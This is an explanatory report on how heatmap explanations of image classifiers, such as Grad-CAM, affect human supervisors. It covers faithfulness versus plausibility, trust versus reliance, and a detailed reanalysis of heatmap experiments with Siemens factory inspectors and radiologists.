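# What makes explanations of image-based AI decisions credible to human supervisors in healthcare, manufacturing and national security

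## How an AI verdict on an image is explained, and what a supervisor does with the explanation

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label to a picture, such as "collapsed lung" to a chest X-ray, "defective" to a photograph of a circuit board, or "truck" to an object in an aerial photograph. Hospitals, manufacturers and intelligence services use classifiers to sort images faster than their staff could alone, but a human supervisor usually makes the final decision. The supervisor, who may be a doctor, a factory inspector or an analyst, sees the image along with the program's verdict and either accepts or overrules that verdict.

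An AI verdict on an image comes without reasons. Modern classifiers are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers, and reading those numbers does not reveal a rule that a doctor or an inspector could check. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) therefore add an explanation, meaning anything that accompanies a verdict to show the supervisor why the system reached it. An explanation may raise the supervisor's trust in the system, improve the supervisor's decisions, or accurately describe what the system did. Studies often treat these as a single achievement, but an explanation can do any of them without the others.

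### From pixels to a label and a score

A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel, or three if the image is in colour. A convolutional neural network, a common kind of image classifier, passes this grid through a series of layers. Each layer slides a set of small filters across its input. Each filter produces a feature map, a coarser grid with higher values where the filter's pattern appears more strongly. The pattern may be an edge or a patch of colour in early layers, and something closer to an ear or a wheel in later ones. The final part of the network combines all the feature maps into one raw score for each possible label.

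Developers give the network thousands of images with known labels, and an optimisation procedure, rather than a person, adjusts the filters until the scores fit the labels. The procedure can use any pattern that predicts the label, including a shortcut, which is a feature with no real bearing on the label, such as a hospital's marker on an X-ray.

A last step, the softmax, converts the raw scores into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. If $y^c$ is the raw score for label $c$, then

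$$p_c = \frac{e^{y^c}}{\sum_j e^{y^j}}$$

The softmax converts raw scores of 2 for "defective" and 0 for "sound" into 0.88 and 0.12. The label with the largest number becomes the verdict, and that number is the confidence score, the system's estimate of how likely the verdict is to be right.

The confidence score does not show why the network reached its verdict, because it reduces the whole calculation to one number. A score of 0.88 looks the same whether it rests on a cracked solder joint or on a smudge in the corner of the photograph. The softmax also divides a total of 1 among the network's labels, so an image that fits none of them still receives a verdict. A verdict with a high score can also be wrong. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so slightly that a person would not notice, and a standard network, VGG-16, then labelled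 it "airliner" with a confidence above 0.9999. This was a deliberate attack and does not measure everyday error, but it shows that the score comes from the same calculation as the verdict and cannot serve as an independent check on it.

### Grad-CAM, step by step

A heatmap, or saliency map, is a coloured overlay that marks the parts of an image that most influenced the verdict. Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping) is one of the best-known ways to make one, and it doesn't require changing or retraining the network.

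The calculation starts from the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. Selvaraju and colleagues chose that layer because its filters already respond to complex patterns such as parts of objects, while its maps still preserve the position of each pattern. Let $A^k$ be the $k$-th of these maps and $A^k_{ij}$ the value in its row $i$ and column $j$. For a chosen label $c$, the software computes the gradient of the raw score with respect to each cell, which is the rate at which the score would change if the value in that cell rose slightly. It then averages the gradients over all $Z$ cells of the map:

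$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The average $\alpha_k^c$ is the weight of map $k$. A large positive weight means the pattern in that map raises the score for label $c$, and a negative weight means it lowers the score. The weight is an approximation because it treats the rest of the network as if it only added up its inputs.

In the next step the software multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together cell by cell, and replaces every negative total with zero. The last operation is the ReLU in the formula:

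$$L^c_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

As a small example with invented numbers, suppose there are only two feature maps, each with four cells. Map 1 has the value 4 in the top left cell and zeros elsewhere, and its weight is 0.5. Map 2 has the value 5 in the bottom right cell and zeros elsewhere, and its weight is −0.2. The weighted sum is 2 in the top left, −1 in the bottom right and 0 elsewhere. The ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so the heatmap has one hot cell, at the top left.

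In VGG-16 the result is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which the software enlarges to the size of the photograph and then colours. The network takes in images of 224 by 224 pixels, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels, and a hairline crack or a very small lesion disappears inside a single cell.

### What a heatmap leaves out

The finished map shows where in the image the evidence for a label lay, but not what the network picked up there. The sum over $k$ merges all the feature maps into one grid, which loses the record of what each pattern contributed. If a third map in the miniature case had added 2 to the top left cell, the cell would be hotter, but nobody could tell from the picture that two patterns had contributed instead of one. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their map easily locates the cat in a photograph, but it doesn't show why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular.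 They responded with a sharper version, Guided Grad-CAM, which brings out details such as stripes and pointed ears. When 43 online workers saw Guided Grad-CAM visualisations of photographs containing two kinds of object, they could name the object being visualised in 61.23% of cases. The viewer still has to identify the stripes and infer that they mattered because they were stripes.

The map also omits evidence against the verdict, because the ReLU removes it. The same paper describes a variant that reverses the sign of the gradients to mark regions whose removal would make the network more confident. The ordinary map also doesn't explain why the network chose one label over another. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the question "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" and places Grad-CAM among the methods that address only the first. Fur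 may be good evidence that the picture contains a dog but useless for telling one breed from another. A supervisor who sees warm colours on the fur cannot know whether the map explains the choice of husky over shih-tzu, which is the kind of explanation a radiologist hesitating between two diseases is looking for.

A heatmap shows which part of an image influenced a network's verdict, but the viewer has to work out why that part mattered. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using photographs from an image search engine, and the heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The researchers inferred that the network had learned to sort by gender. They confirmed this by counting the training pictures, in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They could explain the heatmaps because they could inspect the training data, which a supervisor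 on a ward or at a production line can seldom do.

A map may also make an error look reasonable. The same paper says of several wrong verdicts by VGG-16 that, with Grad-CAM, "these mistakes seem justifiable". This helps a developer who wants to know how a mistake arose, but it may hinder a supervisor, who has to decide whether the verdict is a mistake at all.

### Other forms of explanation

A marked box is a rectangle or outline around the region that matters, which gives a location like a heatmap but without the gradations. An example-based explanation shows comparable images whose correct label is known. Turek, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, illustrates this with a chest X-ray next to earlier X-rays with and without a collapsed lung. A concept-based explanation names features that the profession uses, such as an irregular border on a mole. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial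 Intelligence Program*, contrast two outputs for the same photograph, one that says "This is a cat (p = 0.93)" and one that names fur, whiskers and claws. Written reasons state the grounds for the verdict in a sentence, which a second program often composes after the classifier has finished.

Almost all of these explanations are one-way. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) call an explanation "declarative" if it answers a fixed question and allows no follow-up, and give the saliency map of an object classifier as an example. A supervisor cannot question a heatmap further, as they could a colleague who gave an opinion on a scan.

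### Faithful, or only plausible

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the verdict, and plausible to the degree that it looks sensible to its reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued for this distinction in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, which concerns software that processes language, and it applies equally to images. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes plausibility more bluntly as the power to convince people of the model's prediction, regardless of whether the model was correct or the explanation is faithful.

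Written explanations show most clearly that an explanation can be convincing without being faithful to the classifier. A text generator trained on human explanations learns to produce what people would write, and nothing ties its sentences to the classifier's computation. *CAuSE* (2025), a study of classifiers that take in images and text together, describes a generator that produced "the answer is in the sky above the clouds". This closely resembled the human explanation for that image but left out the classifier's answer. The competing explanation, "yes because it is black and white", included the classifier's answer but sounded odd. A supervisor who saw only these two sentences would probably prefer the unfaithful one.

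Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful, meaning that it does not reflect the model's reasoning. In their example, a judge who believes such an explanation for a prediction that a defendant will reoffend acts on grounds that played no part in the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject two natural ways of checking faithfulness. Asking people whether an explanation is faithful cannot work, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Measuring whether people decide better with the explanation does not work either. In their thought experiment, a text system's heatmap highlights random meaningful words whenever the answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to accept the answers with sensible-looking heatmaps, and their results would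 improve, even though the heatmaps would not show how the system reached its answers.

The system in the thought experiment would help a supervisor who only wants to know whether to accept a verdict, but it would mislead anyone who later tried to find out why an error had happened or who was to blame. The importance of faithfulness therefore depends on how the supervisor, or a later investigator, intends to use the explanation.

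Faithfulness is a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn", since any explanation simpler than the model must lose something, and they ask for explanations that are faithful enough for a given task. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, holds that a heatmap should mark every region that substantially influences the output and no other, and that visual inspection cannot establish whether it does. The type of network also makes a large difference. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), removing the tenth of pixels that the heatmap ranked highest lowered confidence by an average of 0.492 in one network and 0.046 in another.

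### Trust, reliance and a hundred images

Trust is the supervisor's attitude towards the system, while reliance is what the supervisor does, which researchers measure by whether he or she follows the verdict. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) takes this distinction from earlier work by Lee and See and concludes that questionnaires are suited to measuring trust and observation to measuring reliance. It adds that a study that infers trust from behaviour, or reliance from questionnaires, risks measuring the wrong thing.

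People's stated willingness to rely on an AI system is loosely related to how often they follow its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported more willingness followed the advice more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so their questionnaire answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in their behaviour. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of experiments in the field, also reports discrepancies between questionnaires and behaviour across multiple studies.

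Following a system is good only when the system is right, so reliance is still not the most important measure. Suppose a classifier sorts 100 images under two labels and gets 90 right. Supervisors A and B each follow it on 90 images and overrule it on 10. A overrules the ten wrong verdicts and ends up with all 100 images labelled correctly, while B overrules ten right verdicts, accepts all the errors and ends up with only 80 correct.

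| | Right verdicts followed | Wrong verdicts followed | Right verdicts overruled | Wrong verdicts overruled | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor A | 90 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Supervisor B | 80 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 80 |
| Accepting everything | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 90 |

A and B both score 90% on a measure of reliance, and they might also score the same on a trust questionnaire. Yet A corrected every error, while B made fewer correct decisions than the system would have made alone. A third person who overruled ten verdicts at random would, on average, spoil nine right ones and correct one wrong one, leaving 82 correct decisions. Overruling helps only if the supervisor can pick out the errors, and an explanation could improve decisions mainly by helping the supervisor do that.

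A shows appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Following wrong verdicts is over-reliance, and overruling right ones is under-reliance. B does both. One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's output despite contrary evidence. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) likewise points out that measuring how often person and machine agree does not show whether they agreed on correct answers or on mistakes.

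If only 10 of the 100 circuit boards are defective, a program that labels every board "sound" is still right 90 times but finds no defects. Balanced accuracy guards against this by averaging the share of positive cases judged correctly and the share of negative cases judged correctly. Here the program is right about 0% of the defective boards and 100% of the sound ones, so it scores 50%.

Experiments can go wrong in the way the example suggests. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The explanations' effect on how often people followed the advice did not measurably depend on whether the advice was correct. When a system is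 mostly right, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise appropriate reliance overall, and the paper warns against treating its gain as evidence that explanations helped participants tell good advice from bad.

The original user test of Grad-CAM has a similar gap. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 54 online workers explanations from two networks, one more accurate than the other, and asked which seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to +2. Workers favoured the more accurate network by 1.27 points with Guided Grad-CAM and by 1.00 with an older method. This is a respectable result about trust in whole systems, but the experiment used only images that both networks had labelled correctly, so workers had no wrong verdicts to catch.

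### Two lists of what a supervisor needs

DARPA, the agency that funds advanced research for the US military, ran the largest organised attempt to find out what explanations should achieve. According to *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), the agency formulated its explainable AI programme in 2015, started the research in 2017 and ended it in 2021. The programme was meant to help end users who depend on an AI system's decisions or recommendations and therefore need to understand the reasons for them. One of its two model users was an intelligence analyst who receives recommendations from software that sifts images, video and other data, and who must weed out the false alarms. The other was an operator of autonomous vehicles.

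The programme manager, David Gunning, presented the plan to prospective researchers in August 2016. He paired six questions that users ask of an AI system with six things they should be able to say once the research succeeded. The first two columns below quote Gunning (2016), *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, and the third applies his wording to images.

| The user's question | What the user should be able to say | What an answer takes when the verdict concerns an image |
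|---|---|---|
| Why did you do that? | I understand why | The region that counted, and what the system detected there |
| Why not something else? | I understand why not | What separated the chosen label from its closest rival |
| When do you succeed? | I know when you succeed | The kinds of image on which verdicts are usually right |
| When do you fail? | I know when you fail | The kinds of image on which verdicts are usually wrong |
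| When can I trust you? | I know when to trust you | Grounds for accepting or overruling this verdict |
| How do I correct an error? | I know why you erred | The cause of a wrong verdict, for instance a shortcut |

A heatmap gives half the answer to the first question and, in its ordinary form, no answer to the second. The third and fourth questions concern the system's record over many images, which an explanation of a single verdict cannot contain. Gunning was cautious about the sixth. His slides add "perhaps" to the aim of showing users how to correct mistakes, and list that aim under "extra credit" among the measures of success.

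Besides correction, those measures separately covered the user's satisfaction with the explanation, the user's mental model of the system (for example, whether the user could predict what it would do next), task performance, and appropriate trust. Later studies have sometimes merged these. Gunning and Aha report that eleven teams built explainable systems, a twelfth worked on the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator. Under the evaluation plan, users would work with full explanations, partial explanations and no explanations, and also with a conventional system that could not produce explanations.

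Turek, who managed the programme at the time, counted some 12,700 participants in its user studies by 2021. He concludes that users prefer systems that explain themselves, that explanations improve performance only if the task is hard enough for help to matter, and that the effort of interpreting an explanation can hinder users. Their preference for explanations does not show that they made better decisions. One of the funded groups tested 124 people on a simple strategy game with a heatmap, with bars that showed the rewards the program expected, with both, or with neither. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues report in *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process* that only the combination gave participants a significantly better understanding of the program than no explanation at all. A game is very different from a chest X-ray, but the result is a reason not to expect much from a heatmap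 alone.

Turek also concludes that explanations help more when the AI system is wrong. That is hard to reconcile with *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, in which explanations made no measurable difference to how often people overrode wrong advice. The tasks and the explanations differed, and a summary across thousands of participants may hide studies with opposite results. Experiments with supervisors should test whether explanations help when the AI's verdict is wrong, because those are the cases in which a supervisor is useful.

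The second list comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards institute. Phillips and colleagues set out four principles there in 2021:

- *Explanation*: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its output or its process.
- *Meaningful*: the people for whom the explanation is intended can understand it.
- *Explanation accuracy*: the explanation correctly reflects how the system produced the output.
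- *Knowledge limits*: the system operates only under the conditions for which its designers built it, and only when it has enough confidence in its output.

The first principle is deliberately weak. Even an unintelligible or false explanation would satisfy it. "Meaningful" is close to plausibility, but a person can understand an explanation and still find it unconvincing. Explanation accuracy means the same thing as faithfulness. Phillips and colleagues separate it from decision accuracy, since a system can explain a correct decision falsely or accurately explain how it reached a wrong one. They accept that the second and third principles are in tension, because a complete account may be too detailed for its audience and a brief one must omit something. They also warn that explanations can mislead supervisors. A face examiner who learns from an algorithm which parts of two faces to compare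 may judge the pair better if that information is accurate, but may reach a wrong decision if it is not.

NIST's list describes properties of the system, and DARPA's describes what the user comes to know, so the two complement each other. Neither determines who is accountable for an error, because medicine, industry and the armed forces each have their own rules for that.

The knowledge limits principle bears most closely on DARPA's question of when to trust. Phillips and colleagues illustrate it with a program that identifies bird species. If the picture shows an apple, the program should report that it can find no bird. If it shows a bird but is too blurred to identify the species, the program should report that instead of naming one. In both cases the supervisor learns that there is no verdict to rely on, which is more useful than an account of how the program arrived at "robin". Grad-CAM,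 however, produces a map for any image and any label the network has, so it would map the evidence for "robin" even in a picture of an apple.

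## Circuit boards and chest X-rays: the same heatmap experiment in a factory and in radiology

Most earlier experiments on explanations used volunteers and simplified tasks. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024), Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues recruited people who inspect images for a living and ran nearly the same experiment twice, first at a Siemens electronics factory in Switzerland and then with radiologists in the United States. All participants judged a series of images with the help of an AI system's score, and about half of the participants also saw a heatmap. The scores were identical for everyone, so any difference between the groups too large to be chance must come from the heatmap.

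### One design, two workplaces

The factory experiment took place in Zug in the summer of 2021. Siemens supplied photographs of 200 printed circuit boards of four types. Of these, 28 had a defect, such as a missing or wrong component. Workers saw each photograph next to a picture of a faultless board, along with a quality score from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100 (almost certainly sound), and clicked "approve" or "reject". The researchers told them that a score below 90 meant a likely defect and that the system could make mistakes, but not how often it did. Workers had 35 minutes for all 200 boards, about ten seconds each.

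All 56 available employees on one shift took part. The analysis covers 48 of them, who averaged almost 14 years of experience. Of these, 22 saw only the score and 26 also saw the heatmap.

The radiology experiment ran online in early 2024 and used 50 chest X-rays from a research collection called CheXpert. Seven of the X-rays showed at least one lung lesion, meaning a nodule or mass that may be cancerous. The radiologists had to say whether a lesion was visible. The researchers converted the AI system's output to the scale used in the factory experiment, so a score below 90 again signalled a suspected problem. The radiologists also had the same 35 minutes. The analysis covers 113 radiologists, of whom 61 saw only the score and 52 also saw the heatmap.

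### Two kinds of heatmap

The two heatmaps look alike, with warm colours on blue, but the software computes them differently. The factory system is an anomaly detector, a program that learns only what normal images look like. It learned from a separate batch of 200 photographs of faultless boards. The program compares each new photograph with these using the structural similarity index, a standard measure that compares brightness, contrast and local pattern and equals 1 for identical images. The quality score is this index rescaled to run from 0 to 100.

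An anomaly heatmap shows the same kind of comparison pixel by pixel. The software scores how far each pixel departs from the faultless boards, and colours large departures yellow or red and small ones blue. If a component is missing, a yellow or red patch appears over the empty spot. The method can mark a type of defect that nobody has seen before, because it needs no examples of defects. It can also react to harmless departures, and Senoner and colleagues name dust and changes in lighting as causes of errors.

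The radiology system was a convolutional network trained on 224,316 labelled chest X-rays, and its heatmaps came from Grad-CAM. A warm patch marks a region that raised the network's score for "lung lesion". That region does not necessarily differ from a healthy lung, and the patterns in it could be a shortcut.

A factory worker can compare the highlighted area with the same spot on the reference picture and see whether a part is missing. A radiologist has no such picture because, as Senoner and colleagues point out, healthy chests vary between patients, while faultless boards all look the same. The radiologist has to judge from experience whether a shadow in the highlighted area is a lesion or ordinary anatomy.

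Senoner and colleagues argue that the heatmap adds no information "from an AI perspective", since both groups receive the same score. The heatmap doesn't change the system's accuracy, but it does show the supervisor where to look, so the experiment compares a score alone with a score plus a location. A plain box around the suspect component might have helped the workers just as much, and the results can be explained without assuming that they understood how the system reached its verdict.

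### Results in the factory and in radiology

The table gives the averages for each group, with the system's own performance for comparison.

| | Factory: score only | Factory: with heatmap | Factory: system alone | Radiology: score only | Radiology: with heatmap | Radiology: system alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% | 79.1% | 83.8% | 82.2% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% | 90.4% | 90.4% | 71.4% |
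| Right verdicts followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | – | 72.4% | 82.1% | – |
| Wrong verdicts overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – | 57.7% | 50.8% | – |
| Seconds per image | 5.01 | 4.88 | – | 10.71 | 10.29 | – |

Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points in the factory (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) and by 4.7 points in radiology (1.1 to 8.3). Neither group of professionals worked measurably faster or slower with them. In the factory, 19 of the 26 workers with heatmaps did better than the system alone.

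Factory workers with heatmaps found more defects and rejected fewer good boards. Radiologists found the same share of lesions with or without a heatmap, so their accuracy improved only because they raised fewer false alarms. The paper does not report the false-alarm rates, but they can be calculated from the balanced accuracy and the share of lesions found. With only the system's score, radiologists reported a lesion in about 32% of the X-rays that had none (14 of 43), compared with about 23% (10 of 43) with the heatmap. The system alone raised three false alarms, but it found only five of the seven lesions, while the average radiologist found more than six.

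Senoner and colleagues attribute this to caution. Missing a lesion can delay cancer treatment, whereas a false alarm leads to an extra CT scan. A radiologist who accepts several false alarms to find one more lesion may be making a sensible trade, and a simple count of correct answers would undervalue it.

### Five wrong verdicts in each experiment

Factory workers with heatmaps overruled more of the system's wrong verdicts than workers without them, while radiologists with heatmaps overruled fewer than radiologists without them. At face value, heatmaps made the workers better at catching the system's errors and the radiologists worse. The reliability of this contrast depends on how many errors there were to catch.

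The published rates are enough to work this out. The factory system found 92.9% of 28 defects, which is 26, so it missed two. Its balanced accuracy of 95.6% is the average of that 92.9% and the share of sound boards that it passed. That share is therefore

$$2 \times 95.6\% - 92.9\% = 98.3\%$$

which is 169 of 172 boards and leaves three false alarms. In radiology, the system found 71.4% of seven lesions, which is five, and again missed two. The share of healthy X-rays that it passed is

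$$2 \times 82.2\% - 71.4\% = 93.0\%$$

or 40 of 43, which again leaves three false alarms. The supplement to the preprint by Senoner and colleagues prints the same counts. Each system made five errors, and the overruling rates describe how people treated those five images.

Multiplying the rates by the number of images shows what they mean for an average participant.

| Average per participant | Factory: score only | Factory: with heatmap | Radiology: score only | Radiology: with heatmap |
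|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts overruled, out of 5 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| Right verdicts overruled, out of 195 or 45 | 12.7 | 2.7 | 12.4 | 8.1 |
| Correct final decisions, out of 200 or 50 | 186.6 | 197.1 | 35.5 | 39.5 |

The difference in the factory is half a board per worker, and the opposite difference in radiology is a third of an X-ray per radiologist. More participants would show more precisely how people respond to these five images, but the test would still cover only five errors. For the factory, Senoner and colleagues report a P value of 0.007, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce such a gap between two groups of workers. This supports the claim that other workers would react to these five boards in the same way, but it is little evidence of how they would handle a different set of errors.

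The paper gives no significance test for the radiologists' difference. A rough calculation that treats all 565 judgements of wrongly scored X-rays as independent puts it at about 1.6 standard errors, below the usual threshold of two. The data therefore do not establish that heatmaps made radiologists more credulous. The researchers predicted that experts with heatmaps would follow more right verdicts and overrule more wrong ones, but the radiologists did only the first.

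Nearly all of the improvement in both settings came from cases where the system's verdict was right. On average, factory workers with a heatmap wrongly overruled ten fewer verdicts than those who saw only the score, and correctly overruled half a verdict more. Accepting every verdict would have given workers 195 correct decisions. Those who saw only the score did worse than that because, like the supervisor in the earlier example, they overruled the system in the wrong places. With heatmaps, workers did slightly better than the system alone. Radiologists stayed below their system's 45 correct answers with or without heatmaps, partly because of the caution that also helped them find more lesions.

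Workers with heatmaps also ignored fewer correct warnings. They overruled 4.8 of the five wrong verdicts, so they must have nearly always caught the two defects that the system had missed. Yet they found only 26 of the 28 defects in total, so they approved about two defective boards that the system had correctly flagged. By the same reasoning, workers who saw only the score approved between four and five such boards. Most of the extra defects found with heatmaps were therefore ones the system had already flagged. A likely explanation is that a worker who sees a low score but finds nothing wrong after looking for five seconds will approve the board, while a warm patch on the heatmap directs the worker to the faulty component.

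Radiologists had more trouble correcting the system's false alarms than its missed lesions. They found 6.3 of the seven lesions on average, and the system had found five, so they must have caught at least 1.3 of the two it missed. Radiologists with heatmaps overruled 2.5 wrong verdicts in all, which leaves at most 1.2 of the three false alarms. They therefore agreed with at least 60% of the false alarms. A warm patch over an ambiguous shadow is much harder to dismiss than one over a sound solder joint, which can be checked with a glance at the reference picture, and it may even strengthen the radiologist's suspicion.

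### The same boards with untrained participants

Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Unlike the two experiments with professionals, this version included a group that worked without AI.

| | No AI | Score only | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in the analysis | 142 | 151 | 137 |
| Balanced accuracy | 72.4% | 81.4% | 87.6% |
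| Defects found | 53.6% | 66.4% | 77.7% |
| Wrong verdicts overruled | – | 65.8% | 79.1% |

Untrained people who saw a heatmap came close to the balanced accuracy of experienced workers who saw only the score. This fits the idea that the factory heatmap turns inspection into comparing two pictures at a marked spot, which takes little knowledge of electronics. The repeat experiment strengthens the evidence that heatmaps help people catch the system's errors on these boards, but it tested only the same five errors as before. Of the 861 people who started, 430 remained in the analysis, mainly because others dropped out, failed the tutorial, ran out of time or approved every board.

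All the professionals worked with AI, so their results show the effect of adding a heatmap to a score, but not how much the AI system itself helps radiologists. Radiologists working alone might also have found 90% of the lesions.

### Better decisions with almost the same trust

After the task, participants rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that they could trust the system. Factory workers averaged 4.86 with the score alone and 5.04 with the heatmap, and radiologists averaged 3.87 and 4.07. These differences are small compared with the spread within each group. The workers' decisions had improved considerably, but a study that measured only trust would have found almost no effect.

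Other answers are harder to interpret. Workers with heatmaps rated the system's performance relative to their expectations at 6.08, compared with 5.00 among workers without them, even though both groups had received identical scores from the system. Some workers apparently regard a score as an explanation, since those who had seen only a number still rated the claim that the system "provides clear explanations for its outputs" at 4.59, not far below the 5.04 from those with heatmaps.

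One hypothesis in the researchers' plan was that heatmaps would increase "trust", which they defined as how often participants let the AI's correct verdicts stand. This measures reliance rather than trust, and it leaves out what participants do when the AI is wrong.

The two heatmaps also differ in faithfulness, although the experiments were not about it. In the factory, the score and the map are both based on a comparison with faultless boards, so the method itself largely ensures that they are closely linked. For the X-rays, the researchers compared Grad-CAM with two other methods on the eight images that the system had flagged. Grad-CAM's maps had an average correlation of 0.92 with those of one method and 0.63 with those of the other. This makes it less likely that the result depends on a quirk of Grad-CAM, but maps that agree can still misrepresent what drove the verdict.

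### Strengths and weaknesses of the design

The experiments have strengths that are rare in this field. The participants were professionals, randomly assigned to work with or without heatmaps, and the factory task copied a real job at Siemens. The researchers also preregistered both studies, publishing their hypotheses and analysis rules in advance. Those hypotheses covered overall performance, variation between participants and how often people followed correct verdicts, but not how often they overruled wrong ones. The contrast between workers and radiologists in overruling wrong verdicts is therefore exploratory.

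Many of the tests were one-sided, checking only for improvement, which made statistical significance easier to reach. This hardly matters for the main results, because two-sided tests on balanced accuracy still give P values of 0.001 in the factory and 0.010 in radiology. It matters more for the radiologists' handling of wrong verdicts, because one-sided tests for improvement cannot detect a decline.

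More seriously, participants did not know how accurate the systems were. The factory system flagged 29 boards, of which 26 were defective, and the radiology system flagged eight X-rays, of which five showed a lesion. Workers who knew that about nine in ten warnings were correct might have looked longer before approving a flagged board, and the score alone might then have helped them almost as much as the heatmap. Radiologists who knew that three of the eight warnings were false might have challenged more of them. The experiments can't show how much a heatmap helps people who know the system's track record, which a factory using such a system every day would soon have.

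Each factory group began with 28 workers, but five of the six excluded for running out of time saw the AI's score without a heatmap. When Senoner and colleagues included all 56 workers, the effect on balanced accuracy was 8.1 points, so the main result does not depend on the exclusions. The finding that both groups worked equally fast is less secure because it covers only those who finished. The effect in radiology is more fragile. Under one alternative set of exclusion rules, it falls to 4.0 points and is no longer significant.

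Defects and lesions were also far more common in both image sets than in normal work. Fourteen per cent of the images showed one, while lung nodules appear on roughly one chest X-ray in 500. Both groups saw the same images, so the comparison is fair. But a radiologist who has just seen hundreds of clear X-rays may respond differently to a highlighted area than one who expects a lesion in one image in seven.

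Siemens provided the images and funded one of the researchers, Torbjørn Netland. According to the preprint, the funders had no control over the research. The published paper lists EthonAI as a present address, so at least one author went on to work for a company that makes AI software for factories and benefits if manufacturers value such tools. Random assignment and preregistration limit how much such interests could have shaped the main results, but they are still a good reason to want the experiment repeated by a team with no stake in the answer, preferably with more than five errors.

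### Evidence from other clinics and factories

The factory gain is large for this kind of research. Senoner and colleagues contrast it with a gain of 1.5 points in a trial with hospital clinicians, and suggest that the trial's deliberately biased models may have lowered users' trust.

Evidence from other medical images is less encouraging. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* reports a similar comparison among clinicians diagnosing genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. One group saw the system's predictions and probabilities, and the other also saw heatmaps and relevance scores for regions of the face. The support had little effect on overall diagnostic performance, and clinicians found it useful mainly when it agreed with their own reasoning.

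Radiologists may also give AI too little weight in general. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School about an experiment in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI model outperformed most of them, yet AI assistance did not improve their average accuracy, because they underweighted its output. Similarly, radiologists in the heatmap experiment overruled more than a quarter of the system's correct verdicts when they saw only its score, and about 18% when they also saw a heatmap. The best-supported benefit of a heatmap for radiologists is that it makes correct verdicts easier to accept.

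Stefan Feuerriegel, one of the researchers behind the Siemens experiment, later co-wrote *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026), which tested whether written commentary makes such displays easier to understand. In the study, 128 people saw seven AI explanations with and without commentary by a language model. One was an anomaly heatmap of a circuit board with the same scale and cut-off of 90. Across all seven, the commentary raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales. Participants did not have to find defects, so the result cannot show whether the commentary would help an inspector.

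*Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses a measure that is closer to what an inspector needs. Thirty-two people saw product images with a verdict and an explanation, and said whether the verdict seemed correct and whether the explanation helped. The researchers called an explanation misleading if a participant found it helpful but misjudged the verdict. This happened in 3.1% of cases for a system that derives its verdict from named features, and in 11.7% and 18.4% for two systems that generate a written explanation after the verdict. The sample is small, but the study counts a failure that trust questionnaires and average accuracy scores would miss. Heatmaps shown to inspectors can also mark the wrong place, a problem that experiments with chocolate moulds address.

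*From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment* (2026) reviews earlier research on inspection software and finds that it has paid more attention to the accuracy of models than to the work of inspectors. The paper's own tool shows heatmaps beside inspectors' markings so that people can compare them. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) describes a pilot in which a robot and an AI system carried out the checks on a working production line for kitchen hoods. The time per unit fell from 82 to 61 seconds, and operators looked at the component 82% less often, which the project counts as a lighter visual workload. Looking less often could also weaken supervision, because the Siemens workers caught the system's mistakes by looking at the board themselves.

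## Chocolate moulds: what happens when the highlighted area is wrong

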